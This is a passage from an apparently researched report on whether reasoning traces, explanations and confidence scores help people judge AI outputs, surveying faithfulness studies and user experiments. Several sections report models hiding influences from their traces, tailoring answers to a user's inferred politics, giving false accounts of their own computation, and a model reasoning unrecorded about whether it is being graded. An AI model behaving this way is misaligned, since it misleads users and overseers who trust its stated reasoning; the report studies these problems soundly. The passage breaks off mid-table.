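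All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the signs came through a tool than when the message contained them. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the opinion from raw emails or notes than when they read a summary of it. An instruction to name every source and explain its influence reduced the difference between tools and messages in seven models but increased it in four. A user whose assistant has read her email may therefore get an answer that suits her politics, along with a trace in which the model seems to weigh the question on its merits.

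### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test mistakes incomplete traces for unfaithful ones. A trace compresses a large computation into sentences, so it must omit some of it. Many traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures, including more than half in some models. When the researchers gave the models more computation, hints appeared in the traces up to 90% of the time in some settings.

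They also found that a hint can affect the answer by way of the trace without appearing in it. For instance, the hint might lead the model to write a one-sided argument for C, and that argument might then lead it to answer C. This trace could count as faithful under the definition in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which requires the prompt to influence the answer only through the trace. In the notation of information theory, with *P* for the prompt, *T* for the trace and *A* for the answer, the condition is

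I(*P*; *A* | *T*) ≈ 0.

This means that once we know the trace, knowing the prompt as well hardly helps us predict the answer.

The objection is right about what the test proves, but it doesn't help the user much. The one-sided argument did produce the answer, yet without the hint the model would have argued for a different one. A user who doesn't know about the hint will give the argument too much weight, like a juror who mistakes a lawyer's speech for an impartial summary.

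*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which traces tended to be faithful when the model needed them to solve the problem. On easier questions, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on its answer. Hint tests may therefore underestimate how faithful traces are on hard problems. But hard problems are also where most users are least able to judge the reasoning.

Anthropic considers Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning a good reflection of what the model goes on to do. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and it concerns a different question from the hint test, because a trace can be a good guide to a model's next action and still leave out something that influenced it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports that a later model, Mythos 5, reasons at a significant rate about whether someone is grading it, and does not always write this down.

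Asking a chatbot afterwards why it gave an answer may produce a less faithful account than its reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into models' traces, such as an instruction to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists. The models usually left him out, which shows that traces affect answers. But when the researchers asked why he was missing, the models mostly gave other reasons.

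### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its own account. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model, added 36 and 59. The model partly used a rough estimate, such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. In another case, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote out a calculation that ended in 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

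Such methods can reveal what a trace leaves out, and researchers are starting to automate them. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) presents a program that looks for signs of unfaithful reasoning in a model's internals. The program did 28.4% better than a language model that judged the traces. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that a match between a trace and a few internal signals is not a complete causal account, because it may cover only part of the computation.

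An ordinary user cannot check for herself whether a model's reasoning traces are faithful. She would need access to the model's internals, which the makers of closed models do not provide, and the training to interpret them. At best, a specialist can tell her that the traces are usually faithful, which supports only extrinsic trust.

### Understanding and judging the process

Even a completely faithful account of how a system works is useless to someone who cannot follow it. Afroogh and colleagues call this a paradox because accurate explanations of a complex model are too complicated for most users, and simplifying them enough for those users misrepresents the model. They conclude that explanations cannot be both truthful and useful.

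That claim is too strong if it is meant to cover every system. A small decision tree, which reaches its output through a short series of yes-or-no questions, is faithful and easy to follow. Afroogh and colleagues leave such models out of their argument. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a coarse description can be enough if it covers what the user cares about. A teacher who wants to know whether an essay-marking program counts commas does not need to know the rest of its calculations.

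But the conflict is real for large models. In Young's tests, the typical trace for one multiple-choice question ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the model. The upper figure is very roughly 2,900 words. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's reasoning text is denser and harder to interpret than its earlier models' text. A summary is easier to read, but then both the trace and the summary have to be faithful.

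Users may also think they understand an account better than they do. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 participants preferred reasoning laid out as a plan or a set of smaller problems, but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step traces.

A user who understands the process must still know whether it is a good one. Suppose a patient sees a decision tree for choosing the dose of a blood thinner. One branch halves the dose if her kidney function is below a certain level. She can follow every step and repeat the calculation, but she does not know whether the level is right or whether the dose should fall by half or by a quarter. Jacovi and colleagues therefore hold that a layperson cannot gain intrinsic trust in a model for an expert task, however simple the model is. Goldman's novice has the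 same difficulty with an expert's esoteric premises.

A bad process is often easier to recognise than a good one. The patient may know nothing about kidneys, but if the tree used her star sign, she would know something was wrong. Knowing the process can therefore give a layperson good reason to reject a system even when it cannot give her good reason to rely on it. If she finds no such fault, she has only weak evidence that the process is sound, because most faults are harder to spot.

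Experts are better able to judge a process, but they often need less help. A cardiologist who knows enough to evaluate a program's reading of a heart trace can probably read the trace herself. Her knowledge also makes her more accurate, so the program must be more accurate before she should defer to it. Experts gain most from a program when they can recognise good work more easily than they can produce it. For example, a mathematician may be able to follow a proof that she could not have found herself.

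### Good reasoning and right answers

Good reasoning does not always lead to a correct answer. If a chatbot starts from the wrong drug dose, the patient will get the wrong amount even if every later step is sound. A valid proof does guarantee its conclusion if its assumptions are true, and a computer can check it even if nobody finds the reasoning natural, but most questions in medicine, lending or everyday life have no such proof.

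Conversely, a model can give a correct answer after a trace with obvious mistakes. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and later uses 13 without comment. The final answer is correct, but a student who stopped reading at the mistake would reject it. Models have also solved hard mathematics competition problems with traces that contained nonsensical steps. In these cases, the trace was probably an unfaithful account of a computation that worked.

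Knowing that a trace is faithful does not by itself justify reliance either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between measures of unfaithfulness and whether answers were right across models and sets of questions. One measure, which tracked how much the answer depended on influences outside the steps that should support it, rose with the model's uncertainty. The rank correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. Unfaithfulness may therefore be a sign that a model is uncertain, but this does not show that faithful answers are correct. The weak link between faithfulness and correctness makes sense, since a trace can accurately describe poor reasoning.

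A reliable method may also look wrong to people. The model that added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with other calculations can get the right answer, though nobody teaches children to add that way. Afroogh and colleagues note that explanations often highlight suppressor variables, which are unrelated to what the model predicts but improve its predictions. Suppose a program detects fever from skin temperature, and needs the room temperature to work out how much of the warmth comes from the patient. If an explanation shows that the program uses room temperature, a nurse might take this for a mistake, because a room cannot give anyone a fever.

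How much a good-looking process should raise a user's confidence depends on how often wrong outputs have equally good-looking explanations. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones come with an explanation that seems sound to the user. If she sees such an explanation, the probability that the answer is right is

(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.70) ≈ 0.84.

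This is only 4 points higher than before she read it. If only 30% of the wrong answers had sound-looking explanations, the probability would be about 92%. If 90% of them did, the same share as for the right answers, her estimate should stay at 80%. A model that can work backwards from a wrong hint to a plausible calculation is a problem for her because it can make wrong answers look as well supported as right ones.

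### From an explanation to a decision

Even if all four premises are true, the user could still be unsure what to do, because "more likely to be correct" does not mean "more likely to be correct than I am". She has to use what she knows about the process to estimate how well the system will do on her case. The example at the beginning of the report shows how accurate that estimate must be.

There, the user is right 70% of the time on every kind of case, while the system is right on 95% of the easy cases (60% of the total) and 57.5% of the hard ones, so she should rely on it only for the easy ones. Suppose she has to work out from explanations which cases are easy. Let *s* now stand for the probability that she sorts a case correctly, whether it is easy or hard. Her accuracy on each kind is then:

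- **Easy cases:** 0.95*s* + 0.70(1 − *s*) = 0.70 + 0.25*s*
- **Hard cases:** 0.70*s* + 0.575(1 − *s*) = 0.575 + 0.125*s*

Weighting these by 60% and 40% gives her overall accuracy:

0.60(0.70 + 0.25*s*) + 0.40(0.575 + 0.125*s*) = 0.65 + 0.20*s*.

| How often she sorts cases correctly | How often her final answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 100% | 85% |

A user who ignored the explanations and always relied on the system would be right 80% of the time. Explanations help her only if she sorts more than 75% of cases correctly. A user who sorts 60% correctly does better than chance, so she has learned something about the system. But she will be right in only 77% of cases, fewer than if she had always relied on the system.

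The two kinds of sorting error are not equally costly. Each time she mistakes an easy case for a hard one, she gives up 25 percentage points of accuracy, because she replaces a system that is right 95% of the time with her own judgment. Mistaking a hard case for an easy one costs 12.5 points, and hard cases are less common. If she recognises a share *e* of the easy cases and a share *h* of the hard ones, her accuracy is 0.65 + 0.15*e* + 0.05*h*, which exceeds 80% only when

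*h* > 3(1 − *e*).

A user who recognises 90% of the easy cases needs to recognise just over 30% of the hard ones to benefit. But if she mistakes more than a third of the easy cases for hard ones, she cannot benefit even if she recognises every hard case. When a system is this much better than its user on most cases, explanations are more useful if they raise a few well-founded doubts than if they make her suspicious in general.

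These thresholds depend on the figures in the example. If the system were right on only 30% of the hard cases, she would be right 69% of the time by always relying on it, compared with 70% of the time on her own. Sorting cases even moderately well would then improve on both. Explanations are more useful when a system has serious weaknesses that a user can recognise.

She also cannot tell from the explanations whether she sorts cases well enough. Someone would have to compare her choices with the right answers on past cases. With those answers, a developer could also measure how accurate the system is on each kind of case, and could often just label the hard cases for her. If no such answers exist, she has to act on her reading of the process without knowing whether it makes her decisions better or worse.

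## How users respond to explanations and reasoning

Process information improves a user's decisions if it leads her to rely on a system more when it is right or less when it is wrong. But an explanation can also raise her trust whether the system is right or wrong. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which participants used an automated aid to help them judge whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain. At first, participants considered the aid reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Participants given this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

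People who learned why an aid fails kept relying on it, perhaps because the explanation made each mistake look like an understandable exception. This was useful when the aid was reliable, since people might otherwise have abandoned it too soon, but harmful when the aid was poor.

Researchers have often treated a rise in trust as a success. Visser, Peters and colleagues surveyed user studies of AI and explanations in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), and described the evidence that explanations raise trust as mixed. They point out that an explanation can reveal a wrong output as well as support a right one. A good explanation of a bad system should therefore lower trust, and a study that finds no increase in trust may still have tested a good explanation.

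### A price model with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price. Some participants also saw the model's formula, and others did not. One version of the model used all eight facts. The other used only two, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

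The model did well on ordinary apartments. To see whether people would notice a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which few buyers of a one-bedroom apartment would pay, so its predicted price was far too high.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than participants with the black box did, even though they could see how much each bathroom added and so should have found the mistake easier to correct. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. Participants who saw the simple formula had understood it, since they were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed the model no more closely than other participants on ordinary apartments,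 where they would have done better on average by accepting its price unchanged.

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model. The researchers could then calculate the weight of advice, a common measure of how far people move towards advice they receive:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

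Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first guess toward the model's prediction. Someone who guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway, for a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the simple, visible model no more weight than the complex black box. Unlike before, though, those who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the large mistake.

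Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had overloaded people with information, so that they paid too little attention to the apartment itself. People who first price a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment themselves have a chance to notice how odd it is. To test this, the researchers warned some of the 800 participants in a fourth experiment that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again did worse than those with the black box if they got no warning, but about as well if they were warned.

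These results fit the overload account but do not establish it. A warning that points to the problem could help people regardless of why they missed it. The fourth experiment also used only the two-fact formula, and two numbers are unlikely to overload anyone. The formula may instead have distracted people by giving them something to look at other than the apartment.

### Reasoning from language models

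A language model's reasoning might be easier to use than a formula because it is in ordinary language and often includes doubts and second thoughts. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether this reasoning helps people who know something the AI does not.

The 752 participants played hiring managers. For each candidate, they decided whether to hire, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had ratings of the candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. The formula that determined the right decision gave personality fit a weight of 1.5, experience 1.2, and education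 1. The researchers had set these weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the personality rating and less accurate than people with it.

One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The other groups saw an edited version of its reasoning appear word by word. The extensive version gave three lines of reasoning leading to the recommendation, and the brief version gave only one of them.

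| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, extra rating | Accuracy gain from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups appropriately relied less on the AI once they knew more than it did. But participants who saw reasoning reduced their reliance less and gained less from the extra rating, even though they had already made their own decision and knew exactly what the AI was missing.

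The effects are small. A difference of 4 percentage points in agreement is less than one decision in 20. But agreement includes the many cases where a participant's first decision already matched the AI's, so the effect may have been larger when the two differed. The smaller gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because participants who saw reasoning started out slightly more accurate and had less left to gain. In the first 20 rounds, the reasoning had encouraged them to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were.

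The task was also artificial, since a formula decided who was worth hiring and the rating of personality fit was informative by design. A real manager's impression from an interview may be wrong, and then it could be better for the AI's reasoning to outweigh it. The experiment shows that reasoning can lead people to neglect good information, but not how often managers have such information.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could rarely check an answer themselves. They showed high school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw the model's full reasoning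 trace. A third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what most users of closed models see. A fourth saw an argument for the answer, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it, all written by a different model.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
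| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support the conclusion about traces. Participants who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones. They told right from wrong about as well as participants who saw two-sided arguments. Participants who saw a summary also did slightly better than those who saw no explanation, with both right and wrong answers.

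The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among participants with no explanation, at 47%, compared with 42% for those with a trace and 41% for those with two-sided arguments. Someone who accepted answers at random would score 50%. The researchers suggest that participants with no explanation scored badly because they knew too little to judge an answer on its own. This is plausible, but it also means the explanations helped.

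The ranking of the groups is not very reliable. Each percentage for right or wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments by 25 people, so a gap of 7 points, such as the one between 54% and 47%, could easily be due to chance. The 15-point rise in accepting right answers among those who saw a trace is better evidence, though still not strong. Two-sided arguments are promising but need a larger test.

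The same experiment gives a better reason to worry about plausible explanations. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model had written the argument after seeing the answer, so it contained no information about how DeepSeek-R1 had reached that answer.

### How the layout of reasoning matters

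The layout of reasoning can affect how easy it is to check. Lim and colleagues compared six formats that GPT-5 had produced for the same problems, which involved arithmetic, logic or facts from several documents. All the original answers were correct, and the researchers inserted a single error into some of the reasoning. They measured how often participants found the faulty step and how often participants reported an error in reasoning that had none. Participants preferred layouts that made errors harder to find.

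| Format | Found the faulty step | False alarms | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Ordered subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Answer with little reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Participants who read a plan followed by a solution missed the faulty step more than 40% of the time, while those who read plain steps almost never missed it. This may be because a plan can look sensible even when the calculation that follows is wrong.

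The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. Each participant judged only one example of each format in this part of the study, and some of those examples contained errors. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% therefore come from about two and five false alarms. Preferences were also close, with 13 people choosing the plan and 11 choosing plain steps. The main lesson is that designers should not choose a layout by asking users which one they like.

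### Signs of competence, overload and fluent argument

Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations raise trust without making it more accurate. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people seldom analyse each explanation, because it takes effort. Instead, they form a general impression of the system's competence, which the mere presence of explanations improves. This would explain why a brief piece of reasoning had almost the same effect in the hiring experiment as one with three lines of argument. It also fits a finding by Sharma and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, that people who saw only one kind of explanation rated answers equally trustworthy whether the explanations were genuine or unfaithful.

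People respond to what an explanation contains. In the exam experiment, participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they did not. Participants who saw no explanation accepted 57%. If traces worked only as a sign of competence, acceptance would probably not be lower with an unhelpful trace than with no explanation. Some participants may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

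If overload were the main problem, more information should do more harm. The price experiments offer some support for this, because people who saw the eight-fact formula made the least accurate estimates, although the researchers noticed this only when they looked back at the results. The hiring experiment is evidence against it, because extensive reasoning raised agreement no more than brief reasoning did. Deciding first also failed to protect people in the hiring experiment, though it seems to have protected them in the price experiments. Overload or distraction can explain why someone fails to notice a third bathroom, but it doesn't explain well why someone gives too little weight to a fact the researchers have just pointed out.

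Fluent text may persuade people in a way that other displays do not. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared written reasoning with highlighting. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Depending on the round, participants saw a verdict from GPT-4, now an old model, either alone, with a written reason, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both. The researchers arranged for the verdicts to be right 80% of the time.

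When the AI was wrong, participants answered incorrectly about 71% of the time if they saw only its verdict, 72% with highlighting and 77% with a written reason. Without the AI, they got 53% of similar questions wrong, so most of the increase in errors came from the verdict itself. Written reasons also made participants reject fewer correct verdicts. Overall, neither kind of explanation made participants significantly more accurate, and both made them spend much longer on each question. Written reasons therefore increased trust in the AI without helping participants judge when to trust it, which is what we would expect from persuasion.

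Persuasive writing cannot explain the price experiments, because the formula contained no argument. The three accounts are compatible, and each probably applies to some displays. Shortening a trace to prevent overload may not make it any less persuasive.

### Making people think first

Supporters of explanations can reply that these experiments mostly presented explanations passively. A user who receives an answer and a reason together has little incentive to examine either. Buçinca and colleagues therefore tried cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgments as the user makes a decision. Doctors use similar measures, such as checklists and a required pause before settling on a diagnosis.

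The experiment had 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and gave the carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour for each. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Others received the same explanation with one of three forcing functions:

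- They had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion.
- They had to make their own choice first and could then change it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

The three versions did not differ significantly, so the table combines them. It shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
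| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance, but much of it remained. When the AI was wrong, participants with a forcing function still did much worse than those with no AI. They also did no better over all the questions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. For the rest, these averages imply that participants were right roughly 72% of the time if they saw the explanation immediately and 67% with a forcing function. In every 100 questions, forcing functions therefore led to about five more right answers when the AI was wrong and about four fewer when it was right. Anyone who always followed the AI would have been right 75% of the time, more than any of the groups.

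This tradeoff can still be worthwhile if following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice, but it is not the same as helping people judge each suggestion more accurately. Palod and colleagues cite a similar result from Bo and colleagues, whose interventions reduced overreliance on language models but did not make reliance more appropriate.

The experiment also can't show that forcing functions made the explanations useful, because every group that received the AI's suggestions also received explanations. Participants may have examined the explanations more closely, or they may have had more time to look at the meal and form their own opinion. Separating these effects would have required a group with a forcing function but no explanation.

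*To Trust or to Think* reports a modest drop in user satisfaction with forcing functions. Participants rated systems that used them as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They were also slightly less keen to use these systems often (3.62 compared with 3.78) and trusted them slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91), but neither difference was statistically significant. The more participants liked or trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction could therefore choose one that encourages overreliance.

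Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate systems that demand mental effort more readily than consumers, who usually abandon them. One way to demand a little less effort is to leave only part of the explanation for the user to complete. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested such partial explanations with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected short texts. The partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. These tasks have answers that a careful person can check, which is often not true of a diagnosis or a loan decision.

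The blog post *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022) cautions against "small nudge, big effect" claims about such measures. The caution seems justified, since the AI's reasoning still swayed people in the hiring experiment who had made a decision first.

### Who benefits from explanations

Averages can hide benefits for some users. Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' need for cognition, meaning how much they generally enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of participants with a high need for cognition who found the best replacement from 2% to 11%. For those with a low need, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The researchers worry that such designs mostly help people who already do well. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to remove.

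Knowledge of the problem may also matter. In the exam experiment, participants said before seeing each answer whether they could solve the problem. When they said they could not, they judged 59% of answers correctly with a reasoning trace and 47% with no explanation. When they said they already knew the solution, they judged 64% correctly with a trace and 80% without. A trace may help people who cannot solve the problem but distract those who could compare the answer with their own. These groups are even smaller than those in the main comparison, so this hypothesis needs testing in a larger study. The participants who said they could not solve a problem were also not complete novices, since they had studied science and mathematics at school.

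Some people benefit from process information because they use it to look for a model's weaknesses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues chose the odd apartments for their experiment by studying the model's formula, and they had time to work out that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. The participants had a price to estimate, and seeing the formula made them worse at noticing the model's mistakes.

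Explanations can also help ordinary users during a task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations helped when they made an answer easy enough to check.

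## Experiments that compare the two kinds of information

Most of the experiments described so far compared people who received one kind of information with people who did not. Ranking the two kinds from these results is hard because the tasks, systems and participants all differed between experiments. A fair comparison needs both kinds of information about the same outputs. Few researchers have made such a comparison, and most of them compared confidence scores with explanations.

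### Predicting incomes

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and practised on 20 cases with feedback. On another 40 cases they made their own prediction and then chose between it and a model's. Half of the participants also learned how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these confidence scores were accurate.

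Without the confidence scores, participants chose the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the scores, they chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%. This held even for participants who had to decide before seeing the model's prediction whether to leave a case to it.

Yet the confidence scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of participants' final answers. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. A low score correctly indicated that the model might be wrong, but participants found the same cases hard, so their own answers were no better than the model's. When the model's confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already.

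The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. If the scores are accurate, the model is right in about 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of cases in the five bands, which averages 75%. People were less accurate than the model in every band, so even perfect use of the scores could not have taken them above 75%. If they had instead been right 65% of the time in every band, they could have reached 77% by overruling the model in the lowest band and following it in the others.

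Some participants also knew the person's marital status, which the model was not given, but this made no significant difference to how often they chose the model. The extra fact gave them little advantage, because the model scored 83% on test data without it and 84% with it.

In a second experiment, nine more people saw an explanation instead of a score: a chart of how far each fact had pushed the prediction towards a high or a low income. They chose the model's prediction about equally often at all levels of the model's confidence, even though such a chart might reveal uncertainty, since no fact may stand out in a doubtful case. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw no extra information.

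Nine people are far too few to show that explanations have no effect. The experiment gives some evidence that this explanation had less effect than the scores, because the nine chose the model significantly less often than comparable participants who saw scores. But the researchers recruited the explanation group separately, so the groups may have differed from the start. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test on similar census data, with 50 people per group, in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Adding an explanation to the model's prediction did not significantly improve participants' accuracy there either, though they did not test confidence scores.

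### Adding explanations to confidence scores

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had succeeded mostly in experiments where the AI was much better than people. In one of these, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time. The people with help would have done better by copying the AI's answers.

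Persuasion alone can produce such a result. In the notation used earlier, the system is right *s* of the time and the user *u*, and the cases where only the system is right outnumber those where only the user is right by *s* − *u*. Suppose an explanation makes people switch to the AI in an extra share *k* of their disagreements with it, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy then changes by

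*k*(*s* − *u*).

For the hotel reviews, *s* − *u* is 36 percentage points, so if *k* is 10%, people gain 3.6 points without getting better at judging any single review. If the AI is only 2 points ahead, people gain 0.2 points from the same amount of persuasion.

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Each group had about 100 people. Everyone who received the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short arguments for the logic questions.

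On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommendation were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, people with the AI's help outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but no explanation, even one written by an expert, made them significantly more accurate than the recommendation and score alone. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

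The researchers also tried explanations that changed with the AI's confidence. Participants always saw reasons for the recommended answer, and when confidence was low they also saw reasons for the alternative. For the reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes fell in the low-confidence half. Participants agreed with the AI less often on that half, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of those 25 reviews, so a general increase in doubt could easily make participants lose more right answers than they gained.

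This experiment shows whether explanations add anything to confidence scores. It cannot show which of the two works better alone, because everyone who saw an explanation also saw a score. It also cannot show that the scores helped, because no group saw the recommendation without a score.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with a fact-checking language model. Each of 208 participants saw eight claims, each with the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group saw only this. The others also read an explanation, either of the verdict or of why the model was more or less certain. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

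| | Certainty only | With the verdict explained | With the uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Everyone could also open the documents the model had based its verdict on, and this access may have mattered more than either kind of information.

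The researchers balanced the claims in this experiment so that the model was right as often when its certainty was low as when it was high, which made the certainty figures useless as a guide to accuracy. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Written explanations of why the model was uncertain did not significantly reduce this difference.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

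Explanations did much better in one of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by picking the missing picture in a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text by the older Anthropic model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a map of the parts of the image that had most affected another model's answer.

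| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. No group looked at the puzzle again without an explanation, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from seeing it a third time.

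The students also had capability information throughout, because the screen displayed the AI's accuracy as about 76%. Anyone who is right 37% of the time alone should nearly always follow such a system, but the students clearly did not. However, the 76% figure combined one model's result on a large test with another's on only 16 puzzles, so it was rough and may not have matched the AI's accuracy on the puzzles the students were given.

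In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups each attempted ten harder puzzles, and the AI was right on six of the ten. Students without help got 24.6% right. The four groups with help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and their scores did not differ significantly. Students who saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer scored highest. They corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, compared with 16.2% for students who got a written explanation, but with 20 people in each group this difference could be due to chance.

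Students could have made better use of the probabilities. The researchers later applied a simple rule to the same students' answers. The rule accepted the AI's choice if its probability was far enough ahead of the second most likely answer, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have got 69.5% right. Because the researchers devised the rule afterwards, it needs testing on new people, but the result suggests that a user can have good capability information and still not know how large a difference in probability should change her mind.

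In the third experiment, 80 students in four groups each answered ten LSAT questions. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six of the ten. This time written explanations were by far the most effective.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right overall | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
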